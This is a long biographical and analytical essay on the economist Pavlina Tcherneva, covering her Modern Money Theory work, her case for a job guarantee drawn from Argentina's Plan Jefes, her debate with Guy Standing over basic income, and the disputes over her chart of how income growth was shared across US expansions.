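# Pavlina Tcherneva: career, research and public views

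## Education, posts and the ideas she was trained in

Pavlina R. Tcherneva is a macroeconomist and professor of economics at Bard College in New York State, where she is also president of the Levy Economics Institute, a policy research organisation. She is best known for arguing that government should make a standing offer of a paid job, at a set wage and benefits, to anyone who wants one. Economists call this a job guarantee. She began working on the idea as an undergraduate and presented it to a general audience in *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020).

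### From Gettysburg to Kansas City

Tcherneva studied mathematics and economics at Gettysburg College in Pennsylvania and took her BA in 1997. Her discussion paper "Mathematical Model for Full Employment and Price Stability", on the "employer of last resort", came out in June 1996. The American economist Hyman Minsky gave that name to a government that hires everyone private employers leave out, and it is an older term for the job guarantee. In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva (2026) writes that the proposal drew her "largely as a macroeconomic stabilization policy". She wanted to show that an open-ended public jobs programme could steady both employment and prices, with less inflation than the usual methods. She became interested in how the jobs helped the people who held them later, when she studied Plan Jefes, Argentina's public jobs programme.

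Tcherneva first joined the Levy Economics Institute in 1997, as a forecasting fellow. She earned an MA in 2004 and a PhD in 2008 from the University of Missouri–Kansas City (UMKC). The Levy Institute's biography, *Pavlina R. Tcherneva*, lists her as associate director for economic analysis at UMKC's Center for Full Employment and Price Stability from 2000 to 2006. The economist Mathew Forstater led the research centre, and its name was nearly the same as the title of her undergraduate paper.

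### Money, tax and unemployment

UMKC was one of the main homes of Modern Money Theory (MMT). MMT holds that a government issuing its own currency does not need to raise money before it spends, and that its spending is limited by inflation and the supply of workers, materials, machines and other real resources. The theory does not cover every government. Forstater and Mosler (2005) define a "state currency" as one whose issuer levies taxes and has a monopoly on issuing it. US states and countries that use the euro have no such monopoly. Forstater and Mosler also distinguish a floating currency, which is convertible only into itself, from one that the state has tied to gold or to another currency.

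The reasoning starts with a government that taxes everyone in a currency only it can issue. The currency has no use in itself, but people need it to pay the tax, so they offer work and goods to get it. The government buys what it wants with newly issued money and later collects some of that money back. On this account, tax creates demand for the currency rather than paying for the spending. The spending has to come first, because people cannot pay tax with money the government has not yet issued.

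This account defines the unemployed, unusually, as people who want to earn the currency but cannot find anyone to pay them in it. Warren Mosler, a financier and one of the founders of MMT, concludes in *Full Employment AND Price Stability* that unemployment means the federal deficit is too small. Tcherneva (2024) goes further in *Modeling the Currency As a Public Monopoly*, a set of conference slides about her early work. She argues that the state created the need for its money and only the state can issue more, so a state that leaves people unemployed is refusing to solve a problem it created. Her conclusion is partly a moral judgment, and a reader could accept the whole account of tax but still reject that conclusion.

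Her 1996 model examines what follows if the currency is a monopoly. Suppose, for example, that households owe 1,000 units of tax and want the currency for nothing else. If the government pays 10 units an hour, they will sell it 100 hours of work. If it pays 20, they will sell it only 50. Doubling the wage therefore halves the value of a unit of currency, from six minutes of work to three. If the government instead pays 10 an hour but caps its spending at 800, households need to sell 100 hours but can sell only 80. The other 20 hours are unemployment, which private firms cannot eliminate because they cannot issue the missing 200 units.

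Tcherneva then assumed that the government buys equipment as well as labour, and examined what happens when it sets prices and when it accepts market prices.

| How the government buys | What follows in the model |
|---|---|
| Sets the wage, pays market prices for equipment, leaves its budget open | Public employment shrinks in an inflation and grows in a slump |
| Sets both prices, leaves its budget open | The mix is unpredictable, since people can earn their tax money by selling either |
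| Pays market prices for both, leaves its budget open | The most inflationary case |
| Pays market prices for both, caps its budget | Certain unemployment |
| Pays market prices, caps its budget, pays unemployment benefit | The government controls neither prices nor unemployment |

The last row is her description of present policy, and the first is the employer of last resort.

Tcherneva acknowledges that the model is weak in treating the government as the only source of demand. Real households also want money to save and to spend with each other, and real firms sell to customers whose wages come from other firms. In a 2014 paper she added private consumption and investment, using a model in which firms set prices by adding a markup to their costs. She found that if the programme's wage stays fixed, inflation at full employment comes from outside the programme. But the model assumes that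 the government never breaks its rule of keeping the wage fixed. The open problems listed at the end of her slides include how a government sets prices once it has let an economic structure grow up that undermines its own pricing power, which is roughly the situation of most actual governments.

### One recession, with and without a job guarantee

The rival view is known as NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment. According to this mainstream view, inflation keeps rising while unemployment is below that rate. When few people are out of work, workers can press for higher pay, firms pass the cost on in prices, and workers press again. So the central bank raises interest rates when unemployment falls too far, which keeps some people jobless in order to hold prices steady. In effect, the unemployed are a buffer stock, like grain that a government stores and releases to stabilize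 the price of bread.

Modern Monetary Theory (MMT) economists want the economy's buffer stock of workers to be employed rather than unemployed. Their job guarantee would provide a pool of public jobs that grows when private firms lay people off and shrinks when they hire. In a labour force of 1,000 people, for example, 960 might have ordinary jobs in good times, while 40 work in the programme at a fixed base wage of, say, 20 dollars an hour. The base wage acts as a floor for other employers, since nobody has to accept less.

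Then orders fall and firms lay off 50 people. All 50 can join the programme, which now employs 90. Public spending on the programme's wages more than doubles without a new law or a forecast. The 50 earn less than before but keep shopping, so fewer shops and suppliers have to lay off staff. The town gets care work or repairs from 90 people. Under the present system, those 50 would be drawing benefits, if they qualified, and many would be losing their skills and contacts.

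When orders recover, firms need staff and offer 21 or 22 dollars. Sixty people leave the programme and 30 remain. Public spending falls as private spending picks up. The government does not raise its wage to keep anyone, so it never bids against firms for workers. Firms can recruit people with a current work record at a little over the base wage, so they have less reason to poach from each other.

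Mitchell (1998), in *The Buffer Stock Employment Model and the NAIRU*, recalls proposing much the same policy in 1996 and credits Mosler with arriving at it independently. L. Randall Wray (1997), in *Government as Employer of Last Resort*, stressed that spending under the policy rises and falls automatically. He later taught at UMKC and became Tcherneva's most frequent collaborator.

Some Keynesian critics think MMT passes too quickly over the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. They have a point, because a worker who can fall back on a secure public job has less to fear from asking for a raise than one with nothing to fall back on, and that security is much of the programme's purpose. Supporters answer that if inflation rises, the government can still tighten its budget or credit, which will move people from private jobs into the pool of public ones. The risk of a pay cut then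 restrains wage demands, instead of the risk of unemployment. That is surely kinder, but whether it holds prices down as well is an empirical question that the arithmetic above cannot settle.

### Four older economists

Tcherneva's work on the job guarantee draws on Minsky's aim "to divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment". Firms hire when they expect to profit from it, so the number of private jobs falls exactly when people most need them. Only an employer that does not need a profit can keep the offer open. Tcherneva insists that Minsky still meant the jobs to be useful, and thinks that readers of the job guarantee literature have often missed this.

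The link between tax and the value of money comes from Abba Lerner, who wrote the 1947 article "Money as a Creature of the State". Lerner also taught that a government should judge its budget by its effect on jobs and prices, not by whether it balances. Tcherneva's 2006 chapter "Chartalism and the tax-driven approach", in a handbook of alternative monetary economics, belongs to this line of thought. Chartalism is the theory that money gets its value from the state's power to tax and to decide what it will accept in payment.

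William Vickrey, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, argued late in life against the idea that price stability requires unemployment. Tcherneva's first book, *Full Employment and Price Stability* (2004), was a collection of his lesser-known papers on the subject, which she edited with Forstater. With it, the Kansas City group could point to a Nobel laureate who had reached a similar position by a different route.

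Tcherneva studied Keynes last, as a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge in the summer of 2006. According to her website, she immersed herself in his collected writings there. She found that he emphasized hiring people directly, "on the spot", and a large and lasting public role in investment. Textbooks usually associate him instead with general stimulus, in which the government spends more or taxes less in a slump to create jobs. The difference matters for prices because general stimulus also raises demand for workers who already have jobs, and may bid up their pay long before it reaches the unemployed. Her article on this reading appeared in the *Review of Social Economy* in 2012 and won the Helen Potter Prize, which the Association for Social Economics gives to the journal's best paper of the year.

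### Bard and the Levy Institute

Tcherneva was on the Bard College faculty from 2006 to 2008 and has been again since 2012, according to the college. She became a research associate at the Levy Institute in 2007. She has also taught at Franklin and Marshall College in Pennsylvania, probably between her two periods at Bard. Bard now lists her as professor, though older profiles give her rank as assistant or associate professor. She was founding director of the Economic Democracy Initiative, a programme of the Open Society University Network, an international group of universities that includes Bard. She worked with Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign in 2016, and in 2020 the Biden-Harris campaign invited her to serve on its volunteer economic policy committee.

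She became president of the Levy Institute in mid-2024. Her predecessor, Dimitri Papadimitriou, had led it since its founding in 1986, and he spoke of his thirty-eight years in the post in *The Levy Institute Welcomes Pavlina R. Tcherneva as Incoming President*. He served through June 2024, and her conference slides of 15 July list her as president. The institute is a nonprofit named after Jerome Levy, whose son, the financier Leon Levy, was its original benefactor. Minsky joined it in 1990, and it has remained a refuge for economists who reject the mainstream view of money and finance. On her appointment she promised to keep up its research, enlarge its graduate programmes and increase its influence on policy.

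The third promise has been the most visible. On 19 November 2025, in a House office building in Washington, the institute opened a series of talks for members of Congress and their staff. The subject was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose independence the White House was threatening. In its summary, *Levy Institute Capitol Hill Series*, the institute advised Congress to assert its own authority over the central bank and to have it keep its main interest rate between 1 and 2 percent instead of moving it to hit an inflation target. The institute's quarrel with the NAIRU shows in its accusation that the Federal Reserve raises rates when unemployment gets low, not in response to inflation. The 2022 increases do not prove this, because unemployment was low and inflation was high at the same time. The advice was not necessarily the agreed view of the panel, which included Claudia Sahm,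 a former Federal Reserve economist whose talk was titled "Why Fed Independence Matters".

Tcherneva set out the institute's agenda in a letter to guests, printed in the programme for its fortieth anniversary conference in May 2026 (Levy Economics Institute, 2026). The agenda has two parts, checking financial innovation and building economic security for families. The second part includes the job guarantee, and she has campaigned for existing programmes abroad as well as a new one at home. In *Levy News January 2026*, Tcherneva (2026) describes herself as a leading signatory of a call to preserve and extend a French scheme for areas of long-term unemployment, and reports that two related laws had just passed unanimously.

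Since 2005, India's Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act had given rural households a legal right to paid work on demand. On 18 December 2025, Parliament passed a bill to replace it, the National Herald reported in *MGNREGA*. Tcherneva wrote a protest, published by the Levy Economics Institute as *An Open Letter to the Indian Government*, and the economists who signed it included Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty and Mariana Mazzucato. The signatories object mainly to the new funding terms. Indian states had been paying 25 percent of the cost of materials; under the new law, the signatories write, states would pay between 40 and 100 percent of total costs while remaining legally liable for providing the work. Poorer states would then approve fewer projects, and the right to work is worth little without projects. The signatories also object to a power to suspend the scheme,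 which they think would make the guarantee meaningless.

According to the letter, the old programme provided more than 2 billion person-days of work a year to some 50 million households, with women doing over half of it. The signatories also refer to unnamed studies showing gains in output and efficiency. The letter's figures average about 40 days of work per household per year, against a legal entitlement of 100. The signatories concede that underfunding and late payment had hampered the programme for years, so at least part of the gap was probably work that people wanted and did not get, though some households will have wanted no more than they got.

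## Argentina's jobs programme and the case against basic income

In the 1990s Argentina tied the peso to the dollar, opened its markets and cut back its government. The arrangement collapsed at the end of 2001. Protests brought down the president, and the government defaulted on its foreign debt. Unemployment rose from 16 percent in May 2001 to 21 percent a year later, and by October 2002 more than 57 percent of people were below the official poverty line. In the first half of 2002 a new government responded to the demand for work with Plan Jefes, a public jobs programme for unemployed heads of household. Tcherneva and Wray met policymakers and visited the programme's project sites in 2005. Tcherneva argues that jobs help poor people more than cash does, and much of her case comes from Argentina.

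### How Plan Jefes worked

The plan offered part-time work, at least four hours a day, for 150 pesos a month, about the minimum wage when the plan began. Only one member of a family could enrol, and parents had to send their children to school and have them vaccinated. By the second half of 2002 the plan had 2 million participants, about a tenth of the adult population. At first it cost less than 1 percent of GDP. Participants ran food kitchens, day-care centres and homeless shelters, cleaned up landfills and started recycling projects. Some set up carpentry or shoemaking workshops.

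According to Tcherneva (2012), in *What Do Poor Women Want?*, Argentina modelled the plan on the employer-of-last-resort proposals developed in the United States. She advocates those proposals herself, and a government facing mass protests had its own reasons to create jobs quickly. Tcherneva and Wray (2005), in *Is Argentina's Job Creation Project Jefes de Hogar a True Employer*, examined whether the plan was a true employer of last resort. Strictly it was not, because a second unemployed adult in the same family had no claim to a job.

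Tcherneva blames most of the plan's problems on this limit. Some families enrolled two people anyway, politicians promised places in return for votes, and some groups that did not qualify won places by protesting. The plan was also badly managed, and some people collected pay without turning up. Unemployment fell quickly but did not disappear.

The government ended Plan Jefes in stages. Under a decree of October 2004, officials began sorting participants into "employable" and "unemployable". The first group, mostly men, went to an unemployment insurance scheme with training and temporary wage subsidies for private employers. The second group, mostly poor mothers with little schooling, went to Plan Familias, which paid cash without requiring work. It paid 185 pesos a month to a mother of two and up to 305 to a mother of six or more, while Plan Jefes still paid 150. Enrolment in Plan Familias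 grew from 240,000 in 2005 to 700,000 in 2007. By 2010 the government had phased out Plan Familias too, and it now pays a universal child allowance instead.

### What the participants wanted

By 2005 about 74 percent of participants were women, which nobody had planned. The government had first named the programme for male heads of household only, and added the feminine *jefas* after women signed up in large numbers. Reformers saw their enrolment as a flaw, because the plan seemed to them to be drawing in people who did not belong in the labour market. Tcherneva reads it as evidence that many women had already wanted paid work but had no way to get it. The 74 percent figure needs some care, because some men chose not to take part and named their wives as head of the household.

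When Tcherneva and Wray asked women at the projects whether they would rather work or receive a welfare cheque for the same amount, all of them chose work. In a government survey, participants who were satisfied with the plan gave reasons such as learning, helping the community and a good working environment, and income was among the least common reasons. Other fieldwork that Tcherneva cites helps to explain this. For many women the only private work available was informal housekeeping, which they found humiliating, whereas the projects brought them respect at home and in the neighbourhood. The least educated valued the work most. People with more schooling and experience of formal jobs often did not consider it "real work" and wanted their old jobs back.

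The interviews are decent evidence of how participants felt, but they cannot show what the plan did for them. They were informal and covered people who had already signed up to work. There was no comparison group of similar women who received cash instead, and the plan was only three years old. The low ranking of income is also weaker evidence than it seems, because few people would name pay of 150 pesos a month as the best thing about the job, though many may have enrolled because of it.

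The government offered people more money to stop working, and their choices are better evidence than the interviews, but mixed. In a pilot in the province of Santa Fé, fewer than half of those eligible left Plan Jefes for Plan Familias, while in Ituzaingó, a district of greater Buenos Aires, 94 percent did. Tcherneva describes a good deal of official pressure to switch, so the Ituzaingó figure probably overstates how many preferred the cash. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the unanimous interviews.

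Some women who had switched kept volunteering at their old projects. Tcherneva rightly takes this as proof of how much they wanted to work. It also shows that people with a cash income will do community work voluntarily as long as there is a project to go to, which is roughly what supporters of basic income have always said. The real loss therefore came when the government closed the projects.

Plan Familias went almost entirely to poor mothers, on condition that their children attended school and had health checks. It was therefore not a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. The Argentine evidence compares a job with a rather paternalistic form of welfare, and Tcherneva's objections to the paternalism do not apply to a payment that men and women would get on the same terms.

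### The exchange with Guy Standing

The British economist Guy Standing is one of the best-known advocates of basic income. He popularised the word "precariat" for people whose work has unstable hours, low pay, few benefits or weak legal protection. In *Common Goals* (2005), Tcherneva and Wray wrote that supporters of basic income and supporters of job guarantees both think markets and the modern welfare state have failed many people, and that the remedy has to include some universal guarantee. Standing and Tcherneva disagree about what to guarantee. In *Why Basic Income Is Needed for a Right to Work*, Standing (2005) argued that a good society should equalise basic security, including income security.

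Standing (2013) returned to the subject in *Why a basic income is necessary for a right to work*, published in the journal *Basic Income Studies*. He argues that nobody has a real right to work without first having a right to an income. Most jobs put a person under someone else's orders, so he thinks maximising the number of jobs does little for freedom. He rejects a job guarantee as neither feasible nor desirable.

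Tcherneva (2012), in *The Job Guarantee*, replied in the same issue with three criticisms. One is that a basic income depends on the system it is supposed to undermine. The grant has value only because other people work to produce things to buy, so the more people it frees from work, the less it can buy. In her 2012 paper on Argentina, she gives the example that a basic income frees a woman from housework only if the woman can pay someone else to do it. Yves (2016), in *Job Guarantee Versus Basic Income Guarantee*, quotes the political version of the argument, which Tcherneva put to a panel in November 2015: "Just allowing people to not work is not enough."

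This objection would be serious against a grant so large that most people stopped working, but it is much weaker against a modest one. Pensions also depend on other people's work, yet few people consider them self-defeating. A job guarantee depends on the private economy too, for the goods its workers buy and the jobs they are meant to move on to.

Another criticism is that Standing misdescribes the job guarantee. Tcherneva insists that nobody would have to take the jobs, and that communities could design them around work they value. This only partly answers the charge of compulsion. If people who refuse a public job would have no income, they are still compelled in the sense that matters to Standing, even though the law lets them refuse.

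The remaining criticism is that a basic income would destabilise the economy.

### Would a basic income cause inflation?

Tcherneva has made this claim in strong terms. In *What Are the Relative Macroeconomic Merits and Environmental Impacts*, she judged basic income "inherently inflationary". In the paper on Argentina she added that it might even cause hyperinflation, and that at a minimum prices would rise while output fell. Combined with her model of the currency as a public monopoly, the argument runs like this:

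1. People accept a currency because they need it to pay tax, so its value depends on what they have to do to get it.
2. A government that pays a basic income gives the currency away, so people need to sell less work to get it.
3. Some people therefore work less, and output falls.
4. Everyone still has the grant to spend, so prices rise.
5. The grant now buys less, the government raises it to compensate, and the process repeats.

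The argument starts from the MMT account of money, though Tcherneva acknowledged in her own model that people want money for many things besides paying tax. Even if that account is right, the next step ignores the tax side of the government's budget. In the earlier example, households sell the government 100 hours of work, at 10 units an hour, to pay 1,000 units of tax. A grant of 400 units cuts that to 60 hours, as Tcherneva fears, but if the government also raises the tax to 1,400 units, they have to sell 100 hours again. The currency loses value because the government has issued more of it without taxing it back, which could happen as easily with spending on pensions or warships as with a basic income.

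Most advocates of basic income propose recovering the money through taxes. In *The Precariat*, Standing suggests taxing elites' income from rents and investments. Tcherneva could fairly answer that this might not be enough. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so moving money from rich to poor raises total spending even when the budget balances. In an economy with idle workers and factories, the extra spending would mostly raise output, but near full capacity it would push up prices, and the government would have to tax more than it paid out to prevent this.

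A randomised trial in Germany tested whether people work less when they receive a basic income, by paying recipients 1,200 euros a month for three years. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner review the results in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). The payments had essentially no effect on whether people worked. They led to a small shift to part-time work, and recipients paid about 90 euros a month less in tax and social insurance, or 7.5 percent of the grant. These effects fall far short of a collapse in output. However, recipients knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them good reason to keep their jobs. Research on Alaska's permanent dividend, which goes to all residents, has also found little harm to employment, but the dividend is too small to live on.

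The steps about prices remain untested, because a trial with a small number of recipients cannot affect a country's prices. The spiral at the end also assumes that the government keeps raising the grant without raising taxes. A government running a job guarantee would face a similar temptation to raise the base wage when prices rise, but the wage holds prices steady only if the government leaves it unchanged. In Argentina, pay stayed at 150 pesos while inflation reduced its value, even though officials raised the national minimum wage several times. Tcherneva names this among the plan's main failures and thinks the government should have raised the pay. She may well be right, but raising it would have made the wage a less firm anchor for prices than the theory requires.

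Her argument is stronger when she compares how the two policies behave over the business cycle. A basic income goes to the same number of people in a slump as in a boom, so spending on it does not rise and fall automatically, as spending on a job guarantee does. Income tax narrows this difference, since someone who loses a job keeps the grant and stops paying the tax. But a job guarantee would still respond more strongly, because it replaces the lost job with a whole wage. It is therefore reasonable to argue that a job guarantee would stabilise the economy better, and that a large basic income without matching taxes would be inflationary, but it does not follow that basic income is inherently inflationary.

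### What a job guarantee leaves out

Standing's best argument is that a job guarantee limits workers' freedom to refuse a job. It lets them leave a bad private employer, but only for a public one. If the public job is pointless or the supervisor is a bully, they have no other alternative. A basic income would let them leave either employer. In the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief, Kasy and Lehner put this in economic terms, arguing that a person who gets money unconditionally can still choose to work, so attaching a work requirement to the same money can only remove an option. Supporters of job guarantees often worry that employers would use a basic income as an excuse to cut pay. Kasy and Lehner find no sign of this in the German trial, and bargaining theory mostly predicts the opposite, since workers with an income to fall back on can hold out for more.

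Tcherneva answers that being free to work means little if nobody is hiring. She draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who defines freedom as real opportunities to live a life one has reason to value. She takes this to mean that policy has to find out what people want, provide it, and remove whatever stops them from taking it up. A cash payment creates no jobs directly, though the spending may create some indirectly. This seems right and is the strongest part of her case, but it supports offering jobs without giving any reason to withhold the cash.

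Unpaid care is a harder case for Tcherneva's argument. A basic income would pay a daughter who already works full time looking after her father, while a job guarantee would pay her only if it counted caring for a relative at home as a job. Tcherneva would rather share out care through public services, as the Plan Jefes nurseries did, because she thinks paying women to stay at home strengthens the assumption that care is their responsibility. Her approach may be good for women as a group over time, but it does not help a daughter who wants to look after her father herself.

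In Moon Magazine's interview *Guy Standing on an economy that works for everyone*, Standing objects that means-tested welfare makes people prove first that they are poor and then that they are deserving. A job guarantee would have no means test, but some people cannot work and need another source of income. Tcherneva's proposal for Argentina combined guaranteed jobs with a universal child allowance and income support for the sick and the retired. Real Progressives' *Basic Income Guarantee vs Federal Jobs Guarantee* (2016) also lists paid family leave and expanded social security among the benefits she favours. But an official then has to decide who is too sick to work, which comes uncomfortably close to the sorting of "employable" from "unemployable" that she condemned in Argentina. An open job offer makes this less harmful, since nobody classed as unable to work would lose the right to a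 job. But people wrongly classed as able to work would still be denied the income support they need.

The cash benefits Tcherneva lists would cover children, parents on leave, the sick and the old. She therefore disagrees with Standing mainly about healthy adults of working age, and even for them she has suggested a "participation income", which pays people for contributing to their community.

### Recent trials in Austria

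The best recent evidence on guaranteed jobs comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small municipality in Lower Austria. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. Participants could take a subsidised job with a private firm or work for a new social enterprise that did work such as carpentry, gardening and renovation. They earned at least the minimum wage set by collective bargaining, around 1,500 euros a month. Participation was voluntary, and everyone who received a job offer after the preparatory training accepted it.

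In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) had the comparison group that Argentina's programme lacked. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They also compared the municipality with similar towns. The early starters had more income and economic security, and scored higher on an index of what work provides besides money, such as activity and social recognition. The programme had no clear effect on depression or anxiety. Only 43 people answered most of the survey questions, but a comparison with unemployed people in other towns gave similar results, and most of the gains lasted into the following year.

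Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in employment, compared with 216 for their counterparts elsewhere. Most of the difference came from subsidised work, though unsubsidised employment also rose, from 169 days to 198. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the programme displaced other jobs. People who had been unemployed for less than nine months did not slow their search to wait for a guaranteed job. If anything, they found work faster than their counterparts in the comparison towns.

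The costs look less favourable than they first did. In the 2025 draft, the extra spending roughly matched the participants' extra income. The peer-reviewed version, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at 237 euros per participant per month and the gain in income at 102 euros. On these figures, the programme is good value only if one gives fairly high weight to the other benefits of having a job, as Tcherneva would.

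A larger Austrian programme offered people over 50 up to two years of fully subsidised work. In *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026) compared people just above and below the age limit. Two years after the programme ended, participation had raised regular, unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points, mostly in new firms and industries. This counts against the fear that public jobs don't lead to regular work. However, the offer was temporary, whereas Tcherneva wants a permanent guarantee.

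Both studies support guaranteed jobs over the usual treatment of the long-term unemployed, but neither shows whether the jobs work better than cash payments. In Gramatneusiedl, people waiting to start received about 890 euros a month in unemployment benefits, while those already in the programme had an average income of 1,280 euros. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the extra money explains such large effects, but they had no group that received the same income without a job.

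Recipients in the German trial reported large improvements in mental health, life satisfaction and even purpose in life, which is one of the benefits Tcherneva expects from work. A substantial share of these gains lasted after the payments ended. However, trials in the United States and Canada have found weaker effects on mental health or none, and most of the German recipients had not been worn down by years of unemployment. Kasy and Lehner conclude that the two policies suit different people, with basic income as a general floor and guaranteed jobs for people shut out of work. A direct test would offer one group of long-term unemployed people a job and another group the same money with no conditions.

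## Who gains from growth, and the 2016 Sanders campaign

In September 2014 a bar chart that Tcherneva had posted on Twitter spread through the American press. It showed how the richest 10 percent of families and everyone else shared the growth in average income during each US economic expansion since 1949. In 1949–53 the great majority of the growth went to the bottom 90 percent. Their share then shrank in almost every expansion, and from the 1980s the top 10 percent took most of the growth. In the 2009–12 recovery the top 10 percent took 116 percent of it, because the average income of the bottom 90 percent fell.

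Slate's *How the rich conquered the economy in one chart* (2014) called the result "astonishing". Vox called the chart the most important one about the American economy that readers would see that year. Pethokoukis (2014) quoted Vox's phrase in *Why the 'most important chart about the American economy'* and argued that the chart had big problems.

### How the chart works

The Levy Economics Institute published the chart in October 2014 in a one-page brief, *Growth for Whom?*. An earlier version appeared in a 2013 working paper. The economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez compiled the data from US tax returns. The data cover market income, which is income before taxes and government benefits, adjusted for inflation. It includes wages, business income, dividends, interest, rents and capital gains (profits from selling shares or property). Tcherneva measured each expansion from the economy's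 low point to its next peak, using dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Suppose average income rises by $1,000. If the bottom 90 percent gain $200 each and the top 10 percent gain $8,200 each, the top group adds a tenth of $8,200, or $820, to the average, so its share of the growth is 82 percent. If the bottom 90 percent instead lose $200 each and the top 10 percent gain $11,800 each, the top group adds $1,180 to the average and the rest subtract $180, so the top group's share is 118 percent. A share above 100 percent means the other group's income fell.

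When everyone's income rises by the same percentage, the rich get more of the growth because they started with more. The Levy Economics Institute's *Inequality Update* (2017) puts average income in 2015 at $312,536 for the top 10 percent and $61,920 for all households, so the top 10 percent had about half of all income. An expansion that raised every income by 5 percent would have given them about half the growth and left inequality unchanged. Inequality rises only when their share of the growth is higher than that, as 116 percent is.

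The measure also becomes erratic when there is little growth. If the bottom 90 percent lose $200 each and the top 10 percent gain $2,800 each, average income rises by $100 and the top group's share is 280 percent. The top group has gained far less than in the earlier examples, but its bar is more than twice as tall.

### Start and end years

The 116 percent figure depends heavily on its start and end years, 2009 and 2012. Top incomes were low in 2009 because they had collapsed with the stock market. They were unusually high in 2012 because wealthy people took income early, before the top tax rate on ordinary income rose from 35 to 39.6 percent and the rate on long-term capital gains from 15 to 20 percent in 2013. Tcherneva explained this in the Levy Economics Institute's *When a Rising Tide Sinks Most Boats* (2015) and warned that it made 2013 look misleadingly equal. It also made 2012, the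 last year of her chart, look misleadingly unequal. For her charts of whole business cycles, she averaged 2012 and 2013.

Her own later figures show how much the dates matter:

| Period | What happened to market incomes |
|---|---|
| 2009–12 | The top 10% took 116% of the growth |
| 2009–15 | The top 10% took 78% or 82%, depending on whether capital gains count |
| 2007–13 | Average income fell, and the two groups shared the loss about equally |
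| 2007–15 | Average income fell, and the bottom 90% bore most of the loss |

The incomes of the bottom 90 percent began to recover in 2014 and 2015, so their share of growth turned positive, but it was still small by historical standards.

Scott Winship, then at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued against judging the distribution of growth by expansions alone, because a group that gains in a boom may lose the money in the next recession. In *No, the Rich Are Not Taking All of the Economic Pie*, he compared each business-cycle peak with the next one.

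In *Growth and Inequality in the U.S* (2014), Tcherneva wrongly accused Winship of counting some years twice because 1957 ended one cycle and began another. Growth from 1953 to 1957 does not overlap with growth from 1957 to 1960, because the two periods share only an endpoint. She preferred to start each cycle a year after the peak, which leaves out the first year of the downturn, when rich people can lose a great deal. The top 10 percent's incomes barely grew between 1973 and 1979, for example, but the group took 93 percent of the growth between 1974 and 1979. Tcherneva soon added an ordinary peak-to-peak chart, and her 2015 note uses shared peak years as Winship had. On that measure, too, the top 10 percent took most of the growth in most cycles after the 1970s, so her main finding still held.

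### Households, taxes and benefits

Winship's other objections concern what counts as a family and what counts as income. The tax data divide people into "tax units", each a single person or a married couple. A divorced mother with two teenagers who have summer jobs is one household but three tax units, two of which appear very poor. When Winship used household figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) for the expansions after 1979, the top group's share rose even more steadily than in Tcherneva's chart, as she pointed out. The choice of data matters more over full business cycles, since the household figures show the bottom 90 percent gaining in 1979–90 and 2000–07, while the tax data show them losing in both.

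Taxes and benefits make a bigger difference. Once Winship added federal benefits and subtracted federal taxes, the top 10 percent's share of the gains was higher in the 1980s but substantially lower in the next two cycles. The top 10 percent still did better after 1979 than before, but with no clear upward trend since then. This comparison is imperfect because the CBO figures start in 1979, so Winship had to join them to tax data for the earlier years.

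In 2011, elderly households in the middle fifth of incomes averaged $20,800 in market income and $35,300 in benefits, according to ITIF's *A Response to the Critics* (2015), by the economist Stephen Rose. Tcherneva's chart counts only market income, so it leaves out most of what these households received. As the population ages, average market income can fall without any worker earning less. But this explains less of her result than Winship suggested. Without elderly households, Winship's chart of market income looked much the same, except that 2000–07 looked considerably worse. The top group's share of growth in that cycle came out at 410 percent, which Winship attributed to the tiny overall growth.

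Tcherneva defends her approach by saying she wanted to see what the economy does before the government steps in. If one person earned the whole national income and the state taxed most of it away for everyone else, she argues, the final distribution might look acceptable but the economy would be badly broken. That is a fair reason to study market income, but it does not justify telling people that a rising tide "sinks most boats", because families live on what they have after taxes and benefits. Rose notes that the CBO's figures, which include benefits, put the real income of middle-class families 35 percent higher in 2011 than in 1979, whereas the tax data show the bottom 90 percent about 9 percent poorer.

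Capital gains raise another problem because someone who sells shares after twenty years reports all the profit in one year, which makes the top group's income swing with the stock market. The economist Dean Baker, who accepted the basic pattern, made this point in CEPR's *Including Capital Gains Exaggerate Income of the Rich* (2014). But excluding the gains makes the recovery look worse for the bottom 99 percent, whose average income from 2009 to 2013 rose by $451 with capital gains and fell by $127 without them. Tcherneva would rather spread the gains over time, and she cites a broader Levy Institute measure of well-being that counts benefits, public services and wealth as well as income. Inequality has also worsened on that measure, mainly because of income from wealth other than homes.

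Sums as small as $127 are also sensitive to the choice of price index. Without capital gains, the average income of the bottom 90 percent fell from $31,600 in 2009 to $30,980 in 2013, or about 2 percent. An index that rose half a percentage point less each year would have erased that loss.

The shift towards the top after about 1980 holds up under nearly all these tests, but the claim that each recovery since then has been more unequal than the last does not. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New data reveal how U.S. economic growth is divided* shows the top 10 percent receiving between 47 and 59 percent of income growth in each of three successive expansions, and bearing a similar share of the losses in recessions. Their share of growth is large, but far below 116 percent.

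### The exchange with David Leonhardt

On 17 February 2015 the *New York Times* published David Leonhardt's article "Inequality Has Actually Not Risen Since the Financial Crisis", which reported a study by Rose. According to AIER's summary, *David Leonhardt notes surprises on income inequality*, the highest earners had had the largest fall in pretax income since 2007, and government measures had mainly helped everyone else.

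In *What's Wrong with David Leonhardt's NYT Piece on Inequality?*, Tcherneva answered that 2007 was the top of a bubble, so the rich naturally lost a lot of money when it burst, and that the cycle that followed was not yet complete. In the last complete cycle, from 2000 to 2007, the top 10 percent had taken all the growth. She also showed that without capital gains the bottom 90 percent had lost proportionately more than the top 10 percent since 2007. She said she was "not fond" of leaving capital gains out, and four months earlier she had called it "fundamentally misleading" when Winship did it.

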